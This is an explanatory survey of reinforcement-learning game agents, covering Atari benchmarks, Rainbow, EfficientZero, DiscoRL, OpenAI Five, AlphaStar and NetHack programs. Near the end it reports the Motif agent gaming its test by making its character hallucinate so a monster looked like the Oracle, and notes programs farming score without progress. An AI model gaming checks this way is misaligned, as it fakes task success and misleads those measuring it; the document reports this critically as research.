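DQN's published scores were a little high because of how DeepMind chose them. It trained the 2015 version once per game, tested it every 4 million frames, and reported the score of the best set of weights. Liang and colleagues used the final weights from 24 runs. The best weights in a run can be far better than the final ones because learning can collapse. In the game Up 'n Down, many of Liang's agents improved steadily and then suddenly lost most of their skill.

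The starting position also affects scores. Atari games are deterministic, so a program can do well by memorising a sequence of moves. To prevent this, DeepMind began each game with a random number of idle frames. When Liang and colleagues adopted this rule, the score for their first feature set in Enduro, a racing game, fell from 240.5 to 34.9 despite longer training. They attributed the drop to the random starts. The feature set that included movement was much less affected.

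Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, recommend Atari games partly because an independent party made them, which keeps the experimenter's bias out of their design. But researchers still choose how long a game lasts, which actions are available and which weights to test, so comparing Atari scores from different papers can be misleading. A newer version of the software lets researchers change a game's mode and difficulty to test an agent on a variation it hasn't practised.

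### Rainbow and the ranking of ideas

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined in one agent six of the many improvements researchers had proposed for DQN. Double Q-learning corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate the value of its chosen action. Prioritised replay trains more often on the experiences the agent can learn most from. Multi-step learning adds up several real rewards before relying on an estimate. Distributional learning predicts how likely different total rewards are instead of only their average. A duelling network estimates the value of the situation separately from the advantage of each action. Noisy networks explore by adding adjustable randomness to their weights.

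Each idea had improved DQN considerably on its own. To rank them, Hessel and colleagues removed one at a time from the full agent. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), prioritised replay and multi-step learning were among the most important, and removing either caused a large drop in performance.

Such a ranking applies only to this combination. Two ideas that partly fix the same problem can both look unimportant, because removing either leaves the other in place. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also cites later work by Obando-Ceron and Castro, who argued that smaller benchmarks can reveal different interactions between Rainbow's parts.

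The ranking also leaves out tuning. A later version of Rainbow learned from far less data, and *CURL* (2020) describes the change as a better choice of settings. Another retuned Rainbow performed about as well as SimPLe, a newer system that learned to predict the game's video and practised on its predictions. Rainbow had a higher median score but a lower average. A new algorithm therefore needs to beat a well-tuned version of the old one before its gains can be credited to its central idea.

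### EfficientZero: two hours of play

DQN's 200 million frames are about 925 hours of play. The Atari 100k benchmark allows only two hours on each of 26 games, which is 100,000 decisions or 400,000 frames. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, a version of MuZero modified to learn from so little experience.

They reported scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human who has also had two hours to get used to the game:

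normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

EfficientZero's human-normalized scores across 26 games had a mean of 1.943 and a median of 1.090. The 2015 DQN, using 500 times as much data, had a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.959. The mean depends heavily on a few games. EfficientZero scored over 14 times the human level in Breakout, and without that game its mean would be about 1.45. It beat the human in 14 of the 26 games.

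Six of the nine games that Liang and colleagues used to develop their fixed features are also in this benchmark, so the features can be compared with EfficientZero. With one five-hundredth of the frames, EfficientZero scored about nine times as much as the fixed features in Breakout, six times as much in Asterix and twice as much in Q*bert. The two tied in Pong, and the fixed features scored higher in Freeway and Seaquest. EfficientZero's games could last longer, which may exaggerate some of these differences.

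EfficientZero, by Ye and colleagues, makes three main changes to MuZero, one of which is consistency training. MuZero learns its model of the game only from rewards, values and moves, which give it little information per step. EfficientZero also trains the model to predict the internal state that the network computes from the next real screen. This gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step.

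EfficientZero's second change is to predict the total reward over the next few steps, so it doesn't need to predict the exact frame on which a reward arrives. When a Pong player stands still as the ball approaches, for example, it is easy to predict that the player will lose a point but hard to predict on which frame.

EfficientZero's last change is to use fewer recorded rewards from older games and estimate the rest with a new search. With so little data, the agent has to keep learning from games it played when it was much worse, and the later rewards in those games reflect bad moves it would no longer make.

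Ye and colleagues removed each change in turn:

| Version | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| Without consistency training | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| Without total-reward prediction | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without correction for old experience | 1.475 | 0.836 |
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |

Consistency training clearly mattered most. The other two changes contributed about equally to the average score, but predicting total reward contributed about twice as much as the other to the median. The drops in the average from removing each change separately add up to 1.99, while the whole gain over MuZero was 1.38, so the changes evidently interact.

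The value of EfficientZero's components also depends on how much data there is. Ye and colleagues found that with plenty of data, the correction for old experience was unnecessary and predicting total reward helped mainly early in training. Scores for single games also call for caution, since the full EfficientZero scored 25,558 in Asterix in the main test but 6,219 in a further set of ablations with slightly shorter training.

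EfficientZero shows how human ideas can improve a learning system without building in knowledge of any particular game. Ye and colleagues also kept nearly all of DQN's preprocessing. They shrank the screens, stacked four of them, skipped frames, clipped rewards and ended training episodes when the player lost a life. EfficientZero's search couldn't handle continuous controls, such as those of a robot arm, so they divided each control into five settings. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the approach to continuous control.

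Two hours of play was not enough for some games. In Private Eye, the player has to find items and carry them to particular places, so rewards come long after the moves that earned them. EfficientZero scored 97, while the human scored 69,571. More experience and additional components can help with such games. Plaat describes a 2020 system that succeeded in 57 Atari games with an added controller to manage how it learned in each.

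### A learning rule that no one wrote

People had devised the learning rules for all these systems, such as DQN's formula for the target y. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) described it as an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to concepts as basic as value functions and temporal-difference learning. Five years later, a Google DeepMind team that included several of the same people published a much stronger result in *Nature*. Their system, DiscoRL, found a learning rule that beat the hand-designed ones on Atari.

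DiscoRL learns at two levels. Many agents learn to play games by adjusting their moves and predictions toward targets that a second network supplies. The system measures how well the agents play afterward and adjusts the second network so that its targets lead to better play. After many rounds, that network serves as the learning rule, and new agents can use it unchanged.

Some of the agents' predictions had no meaning assigned in advance. According to Google DeepMind's project web page, *disco rl*, these predictions came to identify upcoming events such as large rewards, or moments when the agent would be undecided between actions. This resembles what Tesauro found in his backgammon network, except that here the rule also determined what to predict.

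The version called Disco57 learned its rule on 57 Atari games, where its agents reached a normalised score of 13.86, averaged over the middle half of the results (*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026)). This score isn't comparable with EfficientZero's 1.943, which came from two hours of play and a different kind of average. Because the rule was developed on the same Atari games, its success on other benchmarks, including Procgen's generated games and the survival game Crafter, is better evidence that it is general. A later rule, Disco103, was developed on a wider range of games and performed better.

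The search for the Disco57 rule took about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in all, according to *GREMLIN* (2026). So DiscoRL replaced some human ingenuity with a great deal of computing, much as AlphaGo Zero had done by training without human games.

The system found the formula for the targets, but people still designed much of the rest. They chose the agents' convolutional networks, the kinds of prediction the rule could use, the games and their rewards, and the procedure for improving the rule. They also had each agent learn for between 20 and 200 million steps before a new one replaced it.

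Several projects in 2026 have built on DiscoRL. *GREMLIN* follows the same procedure with smaller agents that receive a short list of numbers instead of a screen, and it used about 1/150 as many steps to find its rule. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* tests Disco103 against a hand-designed method in cooperative games. These are a harder test of generality because a teammate who is also learning keeps changing the situation the agent has to learn about.

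Other researchers use language models to write learning rules as ordinary programs that people can read. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) evolves such programs, while people fix in advance the network, the optimiser that applies changes to its weights, and the training loop. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) also has language models evolve reinforcement-learning algorithms.

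*DiscoGen* (2026) generates practice tasks for systems that discover algorithms. In one, a language model has to improve an agent on Breakout and Freeway without making it worse at games it hasn't seen. An automated process refined the model's instructions for this task and ended up ranking a moderately larger network and a moderate amount of exploration as the best changes. Researchers have long tuned both settings by hand.

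## Dota 2 and StarCraft II: rewards, scripts and human replays

Delayed rewards, which EfficientZero could not handle in Private Eye, are a much bigger problem in Dota 2 and StarCraft II. In 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at a restricted version of Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the highest league of human players in StarCraft II. Both programs learned mostly from games against versions of themselves, but neither learned from wins and losses alone. OpenAI's team added rewards they had designed, and DeepMind's team also trained AlphaStar on human games.

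### Why a win says so little

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's main building. Each player controls one hero, who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program OpenAI Five makes about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game and 150 in a Go game. The program chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at a typical step, depending on the hero, and sees only the parts of the map near its own team.

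In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base and can command hundreds of units. An action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act next. There are about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, according to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

A program that learns only from the result of a game gets one piece of information about thousands of decisions. It can also get stuck on one strategy. Vinyals and colleagues describe a program that has learned to fight with ground units. Its first attempts to use aircraft will go badly, so it learns to go back to ground units. To discover that aircraft are worth having, it would need to build them and use them well by chance, over thousands of steps.

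### What OpenAI Five did not have to learn

At each step, OpenAI Five receives about 16,000 values that describe the game, such as every visible unit's position and health, instead of an image of the screen. Berner and colleagues wanted to study planning rather than vision, and drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. Most of these values are plain facts, but a few took some work to produce. For example, hand-written code estimated how many enemy creatures were attacking each unit.

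Hand-written scripts also controlled which items a hero bought, which it kept ready for use, the order in which it improved its abilities, and what the team's courier did. Berner and colleagues thought the program would eventually play better without these scripts, but they left them in because it was already superhuman.

OpenAI reported no ablation of the scripts, but its experience with "buyback", which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero at once, suggests how much they helped. When the team first gave this decision to the network, the network used buyback worse than the script had, and the rest of its strategy began adapting to games in which everyone misused it. The team had to phase the change in gradually, so the script had at least saved some training.

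Before a game, the teams take turns choosing heroes. OpenAI Five combined search and evaluation to do this, as classical game programs do to choose moves. Its network estimated its chance of winning with each of the 4.9 million possible line-ups, and a minimax search used these estimates to pick each hero.

That number was manageable because OpenAI Five supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. The team also barred items that let a player control several units. The limit on heroes may have mattered less than it seems, because early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower. Canaan and colleagues report that players complained about other simplifications, including an invulnerable courier for each player. OpenAI switched to the normal shared courier in August 2018, and OpenAI Five lost both games against professionals at that month's world championship.

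### The designed reward

Berner and colleagues wrote the reward function at the start of the project, from team members' knowledge of the game, and changed it little afterwards. Some of its entries were:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | Whole team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | One hero |
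| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |

The designers penalized kills because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and they thought the total reward was too high without the penalty.

Heroes are far more powerful late in the game and collect rewards faster, so the team multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. They also controlled how much the heroes shared:

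r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

ρ_i is what hero i earned, ρ̄ is the team's average, and τ is a setting called team spirit. Suppose a hero collects 500 gold ten minutes into the game while its teammates earn nothing. The gold is worth 500 × 0.006 = 3, which the time adjustment reduces to 1.8. The team's average is 0.36. With τ at 0.5, the hero receives 0.9 + 0.18 = 1.08 and each teammate receives 0.18. The program then subtracts the opponents' average reward, so that one team's gain is the other's loss. Low values of τ helped early in training, when heroes were still learning to fight, and OpenAI raised τ later.

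Berner and colleagues called the designed rewards important for successful training, so they were surprised by how well the program did in a small experiment that rewarded it only for winning. It reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating scale on which random play scores 0 and a player with a lead of 8.3 points wins about 80% of games. A hand-written program that could beat beginners but not amateurs scored about 100. The program learned much more slowly than with the designed rewards, and the version that beat the world champions scored 254. The experiment showed that the program could learn to play competently without the designed rewards, but it was too small to show whether rewarding only wins could have produced a champion.

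Another part of the reward penalised heroes for leaving assigned areas of the map. The team added it because the heroes had developed a habit of moving as a group of five, which sacrificed resources elsewhere. In an ablation, the penalty made little difference, so some of the knowledge people put into a successful system may contribute nothing.

### Ten months of changes to one network

OpenAI Five trained from June 2018 to April 2019 while its developers kept changing its inputs, its actions and the size of its network. The game's publisher was changing the rules as well. Starting again each time would have been too expensive, so the team transferred the learned weights to each new design, which they called surgery. If a layer computes y = Wx and the developers add new inputs to x, they extend the weights to

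Ŵ = [W 0]

The zeros make the network ignore the new inputs at first, so it plays exactly as before. Training then changes the zeros if the new information is useful. The team performed more than 20 of these operations.

Afterwards OpenAI trained a second network, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. It won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 770 for the original by the championship match. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ calculations per second for a day.) The lessons from ten months of development therefore reduced the computing needed by at least a factor of five. This figure is rough, partly because surgery seems to have left the original network stuck at a lower level. The computing totals also include only the computers that updated the weights, which made up about 30% of the cost.

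OpenAI had expected to need new algorithmic ideas for Dota 2, but concluded that the fundamental improvement it needed was scale. Engineering still played a large role, because achieving that scale was most of the research effort. In tests of early training, using each piece of game data two or three times instead of once halved the speed of learning. Training on data only a few minutes old also slowed learning considerably. The engineers therefore had to build a system that moved fresh data between thousands of machines, which took a lot of skill but no knowledge of Dota 2.

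In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them. Berner and colleagues counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, but without those the figure is still 99.0%. OpenAI Five lost 42 games, ten of them in a row to the same team, according to Canaan and colleagues. That team had probably found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly, as later researchers did with KataGo.

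### AlphaStar's human examples

AlphaStar began by imitating people. Vinyals and colleagues trained a network to predict human actions in 971,000 replays, or recorded games, by the top 22% of players. They then refined it on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. The resulting program beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 96% of games where both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races. DeepMind (2019) put Elite at around gold level for a human, well below the top leagues.

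Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Human games still influenced training in two ways. Training penalised AlphaStar whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. AlphaStar also often received extra reward for staying close to a target taken from a human game, which listed the first 20 units and buildings the player had made and everything that appeared later. Many human games include aircraft, so AlphaStar kept practising with them even before they helped it win.

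StarCraft strategies can also beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, so a program that trains only against its latest version may go round forever. DeepMind therefore trained 12 agents in a league with saved copies of earlier ones. Main agents had to beat everyone. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. An agent A often met opponent B with a probability proportional to

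(1 − P[A beats B])^p

where p is a positive number that sets how strongly to favour difficult opponents. If p is 2 and A beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the values are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. A then plays the hardest opponent in 71% of these games and the easiest in 1%.

The league trained for 44 days, with 32 TPUs for each agent. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates that repeating this would cost about $3.2 million at cloud prices. On the public game server, the final agents were rated 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, above 99.8% of ranked players. The agents trained only by imitation averaged 3,699, above 84% of players.

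The imitation-only agents were therefore about as strong as the weaker players in the replays, and the rest of the final agents' strength came from reinforcement learning. By the server's rating formula, the imitation-only agents would almost never beat the final ones.

### What happened without the human games

Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect of the human data in a simpler setting, with one map, only Protoss players and much shorter training. In the ratings below, a program that never acts scores 0, the easiest built-in opponent scores 418 and the built-in Elite opponent scores 603.

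| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| With a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| With targets from human games | 1,540 |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 |
| With league exploiters | 1,824 |

Without human data, AlphaStar was weaker than the easiest built-in opponent. Human games added 1,391 points in this test, while the two kinds of exploiter together added 284. The gain from reinforcement learning also depended strongly on how human data was used. Reinforcement learning added about 600 points to the imitation network when it stayed close to human play, but only 84 when human games just provided the starting weights. AlphaStar evidently needed human examples throughout training because it would otherwise stop exploring much of what people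 do.

The test does not show that StarCraft II is impossible to learn from scratch, because each run lasted only 10 billion steps. In the full league, each agent's learner processed about 50,000 steps a second for 44 days, or about 190 billion in total, although it used each step twice. A much longer run without human data might have done considerably better.

Other ablations show that AlphaStar also depended heavily on engineering that had little to do with strategy. Improvements to the network's design raised the imitation agent's win rate against Elite from 7% to 87%, before it was refined on stronger players' games. During training, AlphaStar's value estimates could also use information about the opponent that is hidden in a real game, which raised its average win rate from 22% to 82% in a separate test against fixed opponents.

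### Two ways to supply what people know

OpenAI and DeepMind faced similar problems and solved them with different kinds of human input:

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards besides winning | Gold, experience, buildings and others | Closeness to human strategies |
| Use of human games | Only to vary item purchases in training | 971,000 replays |
| What to buy or build | Scripted | Learned with guidance from replays |
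| Training opponents | Current version (80%) and older ones (20%) | League with exploiters |

To design a reward, someone has to state what leads to winning. Players can demonstrate a good strategy in replays without being able to explain it, so nobody at DeepMind had to decide how much a tower was worth. Human data is therefore not a hand-crafted feature, since the network has to learn which patterns in the replays matter.

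But AlphaStar didn't learn from scratch either, because imitating human replays let it skip most of the search for strategies that had taken people years to discover. AlphaGo had used human games for a similar purpose before AlphaGo Zero showed that Go didn't require them. DeepMind published no such successor for StarCraft II. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a large collection of demonstrations and that choosing which facts to record from each game took domain knowledge, so AlphaStar's use of replays included some hand-crafting.

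We can't tell from the two sets of ablations which kind of input was more valuable. OpenAI removed the designed rewards from a program that still had its scripts, while DeepMind removed human data from one that had no scripts. The games and rating scales also differ.

### Precision and direct access to the game

Critics argued that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had unfair advantages over people. Canaan and colleagues cite a *Motherboard* article that called OpenAI Five's interface "basically cheating" and proposed that the program learn from the screen. The main complaint about AlphaStar was that an early version controlled many units at once with superhuman efficiency.

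Berner and colleagues replied that OpenAI Five received only information that a human could also obtain, although a human could not see it all at once. They measured its average reaction time at 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a typical person, and did not think these differences seriously distorted the comparison with human players.

DeepMind changed AlphaStar instead. The version that played on the public server had to move a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. The professional player Dario Wünsch said its control was excellent but did not feel superhuman. He was on the team and an author of the paper, so his opinion is not independent. The camera did make AlphaStar weaker, since imitation agents beat Elite in 87% of games with it and 96% without it. But in the ablations, relaxing the limit on actions made AlphaStar weaker, possibly because it then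 spent its training on controlling units precisely instead of exploring strategies.

These restrictions make AlphaStar's rating a fairer measure of strategy, but it still had the advantage of receiving a list of units from the game's software, as OpenAI Five did. DQN had to learn to find objects in an image. The success of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar shows what learning can do with planning and control after engineers have removed the problem of vision.

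### Later attempts with less help

Human input mattered more when researchers had less computing power. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that a faithful copy of AlphaStar's methods failed with orders of magnitude less computation. The program reached the level of expert human players only after its developers added other techniques, including one that used hand-written rules to guide its choices. Wu's Go features had similarly reduced the computing needed.

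The best recent evidence that such help is unnecessary comes from Generals.io, a simpler game in which two players expand their armies across a mostly hidden grid and try to capture each other's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program from random weights for seven days on four GPUs. They used no human games and no league, and rewarded the program only for the result. It ranked first on the public ladder for ten weeks and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. An earlier program by two of the same researchers used expert replays and designed rewards, but only reached the top 25.

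People still helped the new program get its first wins. Starting with the bases at their normal distance didn't work, because a program playing at random almost never captures one. The researchers first placed the bases 2 to 6 steps apart, then moved them further apart in five stages. They also designed the input, which included a memory of where the enemy base was. Their simulator could run over 40 million turns a second on one GPU, so practice took very little computing. Generals.io also offers fewer than 5,000 possible actions per turn, so the result may not carry over to StarCraft II.

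A different approach leaves the programming to a language model. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of StarCraft II, access to the game and an empty file. The agents wrote a program, tested it and revised it, and the finished program played without further help from the model. In one session, an agent noticed that a win had taken almost the maximum time allowed. It found that its army was wandering because the program had no record of where the enemy's buildings were, so it added a systematic search of the map. The next test took 67% less time.

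Programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games against the strongest built-in opponent, which is allowed to cheat. Those written by an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, won none. No person wrote the rules or supplied replays, but the models had probably learned a good deal about StarCraft from human writing. Huang and Xiao tested them only against built-in opponents, so it is unknown how the programs would do against the Grandmasters AlphaStar faced.

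## NetHack: a game where hand-written programs beat trained ones

In backgammon, Go and StarCraft II, programs that learned to play became stronger than hand-written ones. In NetHack, however, hand-written programs took the first three places in a public contest in 2021, and networks later trained on billions of the winning program's moves still played far worse than it did.

### What makes the game hard

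NetHack is a single-player game from 1987 that draws its world in text characters. The player controls an adventurer, such as a Samurai or a Tourist, who must descend about 50 dungeon levels, find the Amulet of Yendor and bring it back to the surface. Players call a win an ascension.

NetHack generates a new dungeon for each game, so a program can't memorise a route as it might in Atari. Death is permanent, so one mistake can end a game and send the player back to the top. A winning game takes hundreds of thousands of steps, many times more than OpenAI Five needed for a game of Dota 2.

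NetHack has hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects, and their rules interact. The ray from a wand bounces off walls, old corpses can poison whoever eats them, and engraving the word "Elbereth" on the floor keeps weaker monsters away. The screen shows only the current level, and the player often has to work out what an item does. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), people often need years to win for the first time, even with the NetHack Wiki, an online guide.

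### The 2021 contest

In *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report on a contest they organised at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. One track was for programs that relied on a neural network, and another was for programs without one, which the organisers called symbolic. The organisers also gave prizes for the best program overall and the best from an academic or independent team. The contest drew 483 entrants and 631 submissions.

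The organisers rotated the starting character, so a program had to play weak roles as well as strong ones. They ranked programs by number of wins, then by median in-game score, then by mean score. Each final submission played 4,096 games. No program won any of the more than half a million evaluation games, so the median score decided the ranking.

The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of about 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry. The best single game in AutoAscend's track scored five times as high as the best in the neural track. But 5,300 is a low score. The NetHack Wiki counts players with under 2,000 points as beginners, and winning human games average 6.98 million.

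Even in the neural track, the top two entries relied partly on human engineering. The winner, RAPH, used rules to explore, eat and manage items, and switched to a trained network, which also received hand-crafted features, only when a monster was near. KakaoBrain, in second place, trained its networks from scratch, but its developers had reorganised the game's actions and designed extra rewards for five difficult roles. Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, named before OpenAI's GPT-5 existed, came third and was the best entry to learn entirely from data.

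According to the organisers' NetHack Challenge results page, both winning symbolic teams had meant to enter the neural track but found that their hand-written methods scaled better. They had no starter code, while neural teams could build on two ready-made programs.

### How AutoAscend was organised

AutoAscend has one part that keeps records and another that makes decisions. The first reads the screen and stores details of every level visited, including its stairs and shops, the ages of corpses, and how often the program has searched each square. It also identifies unknown items by combining clues such as their price in a shop.

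The second part chooses among strategies, each for one kind of task. A more urgent strategy can interrupt a less urgent one. If a monster appears while AutoAscend is exploring, the combat strategy takes over, and if the character is badly hurt, emergency healing interrupts the fight.

In combat, the program considers 34 actions. It can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, engrave "Elbereth", or wait. It scores each action with a formula and takes the one with the highest score, much as older versions of Stockfish scored positions with hand-written terms. The developers took the damage calculations from NetHack's source code and wiki.

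Three rules for food significantly improved AutoAscend, especially in roles that fight badly. It eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full. If there are none, it eats its rations when hungry. As a last resort, it prays when fainting, but at most once every 500 turns.

### Why score is a poor guide to progress

According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), AutoAscend's plan was to stay on the first dungeon level until its character had killed enough monsters to reach experience level 8, and then descend quickly. This suited a contest decided by median score, because weak characters survive longer near the surface and can collect points there.

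Hambro and colleagues found that some programs hardly ever left the first level, and that others seemed to stop playing once they had enough points. Many characters starved, probably because characters that don't explore run out of food.

A player can win NetHack with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to keep their score low. When AutoAscend played a Valkyrie, one of the strongest roles, it scored more than 30,000 points in 1 game in 20 but was still far from winning.

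### Networks that imitate AutoAscend

In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) investigated why networks did so much worse. They modified AutoAscend to record which strategy it was using at each step, then had it play about 110,000 games, or 3.2 billion steps. They trained networks to predict AutoAscend's next key press from the screen, each for 48 hours on one GPU.

The basic network was an LSTM, which carries memory from step to step. A hierarchical version first predicted AutoAscend's current strategy, then chose which key to press using a set of layers specific to that strategy. Another version added a transformer, the design behind modern language models, to process 64 steps of history. Some networks were also trained with reinforcement learning while they learned to imitate AutoAscend.

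| Player | Mean score | Median score | Mean dungeon level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 658 | 403 | 1.11 |
| With hierarchy | 931 | 614 | 1.09 |
| With transformer | 1,318 | 914 | 1.36 |
| With transformer and hierarchy | 1,151 | 731 | 1.26 |
| With reinforcement learning | 1,204 | 779 | 1.07 |
| With reinforcement learning and hierarchy | 1,551 | 972 | 1.09 |
| AutoAscend | 8,556 | 4,918 | 3.10 |

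The basic network's mean score was 7,898 points below AutoAscend's. Hierarchy closed about 3% of that gap, the transformer 8%, and the best combination 11%. The effect of hierarchy depended heavily on the rest of the design. It raised the basic network's score by 273 points but lowered the transformer version's by 167.

Larger models and more data didn't help much either. A transformer with twice as many parameters did worse than the smaller one. When Piterbarg and colleagues varied the number of training games from 10 to 100,000, the mean score levelled off at around 1,000. They concluded that more recorded games alone would not be enough to match AutoAscend.

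The table also shows that a program can raise its score without making more progress in the game. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the basic network's score, but the network got no deeper into the dungeon. The version with the highest score seldom left the first level.

One likely reason for the remaining gap is that the recordings contain AutoAscend's moves but not the stored information it used to choose them. For example, AutoAscend uses a corpse's recorded age to judge whether it is safe to eat, while a network has to keep track of when the monster died. Performance fell sharply when Piterbarg and colleagues removed the LSTM from the transformer version, leaving it with only the last 64 steps, which is consistent with memory being part of the problem.

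### Language models and BALROG

Language models have probably read a good deal about NetHack, an advantage these networks lacked. Yet *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a benchmark of six game environments, found that every model tested was very far from solving NetHack.

BALROG measures progress by the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the program reached, not by the in-game score. The result is how often human players who got that far went on to win. A result of 20% doesn't mean the program would win one game in five, because a human at the same point may be better equipped and will usually play better from there.

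Results have improved a great deal since 2024. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best game on BALROG's leaderboard scored 20.6%, which GPT-6 Astra reached in one of five attempts. The paper's own system let a language model search a log of everything it had seen and done. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the best of ten first games reached 25.7%.

When the model kept its log over five games in a row, its best result averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log, and the highest was 40.8%. But all five games used the same random seed, which controls how NetHack generates the dungeon. The model may have learned about one particular dungeon, which a normal player can't do. The log helped only modestly in the first game.

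These are also mostly best results. BALROG runs each task only 5 to 25 times, according to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, compared with thousands of runs in the 2021 contest.

### Giving language models hand-written skills

Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, 2026) measured how much hand-written code helps a language model play NetHack. They wrote 78 skills in Python, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster, and tested 14 models with the skills or with single game commands. Both versions kept the same map and inventory records, so the comparison isolates the effect of the skills.

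With single commands, the models reached dungeon level 1.19 on average and scored 0.69% on BALROG's progress measure. With skills, they reached level 2.88 and scored 1.98%, at about one-seventh of the cost. GPT-5 reached level 4 in 84% of its games with skills and in 3% without them.

Skills also helped models learn. After the same number of reinforcement-learning updates, a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, reached level 1.54 with single commands and 5.51 with skills. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of skills, because one skill can carry out many commands, so each decision exposed the model to more of the game.

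The language models could sometimes fill gaps in the code. If a character falls into a vault, a guard demands that it drop its gold before leaving. AutoAscend's developers had written a rule for this, but Cupiał and colleagues' library had no skill for it. After several useless calls, GPT-5 dropped the gold with single commands, walked out and went back to using skills.

### Whether the hand-written lead still stands

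Whether hand-written programs beat trained ones at NetHack depends on the measure. AutoAscend still scores well above the networks trained on the game. The best small model that Cupiał and colleagues trained, which first imitated a larger model's games, averaged 1,016 points to AutoAscend's 8,556. But it reached level 5.86 on average, compared with 3.10 for AutoAscend. The two tests used different settings, and the small model relied on hand-written skills, so its higher average level can't be credited to learning alone.

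We can't tell whether AutoAscend beats the strongest language models. Fox and colleagues compared their agent with other language-model agents, not with AutoAscend. They also limited each game to 20,000 actions, while AutoAscend's median game in the imitation data lasted about 27,500 steps, so its slow start would put it at a disadvantage. Running AutoAscend under BALROG's rules would take few resources and would mostly answer the question. None of these programs comes close to winning reliably.

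### Three explanations for the lead

Sparse reward, the most obvious explanation, can't explain the whole gap. It may explain why trained programs struggle to discover good strategies by themselves. No program in the contest ever won the game, so none could learn from winning, and many teams designed extra rewards, as OpenAI had for Dota 2. But a network that imitates AutoAscend doesn't need a reward, and the best of those networks got less than a fifth of AutoAscend's score, even with reinforcement learning added.

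Richer rewards have their own problems. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent called Motif with rewards based on a language model's assessment of progress in NetHack. Motif achieved an unprecedented 40% success rate at finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. But the agent had learned to make its character hallucinate, which changes how monsters look on the screen, and the test counted a monster that looked like the Oracle as the real one.

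Written knowledge clearly helped AutoAscend, since its developers used the wiki and the game's code. Language models have probably absorbed much of the same material, yet most of them hardly got past the first level when they played by issuing single commands. Knowing the rules is evidently not enough if a model can't turn them into thousands of sensible steps. The vault example suggests this knowledge becomes more useful once code handles the routine work.

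A lack of training compute is the hardest explanation to rule out. KakaoBrain trained six networks for 10 billion steps each on 16 GPUs, which took about 110 GPU-days at the speed the team reported. AlphaStar's league used nearly 17,000 TPU-days, roughly 150 times as many, though the chips differ. The flat results from larger models and more recorded games are only weak evidence against this explanation, because each of those networks trained for just two days on one GPU.

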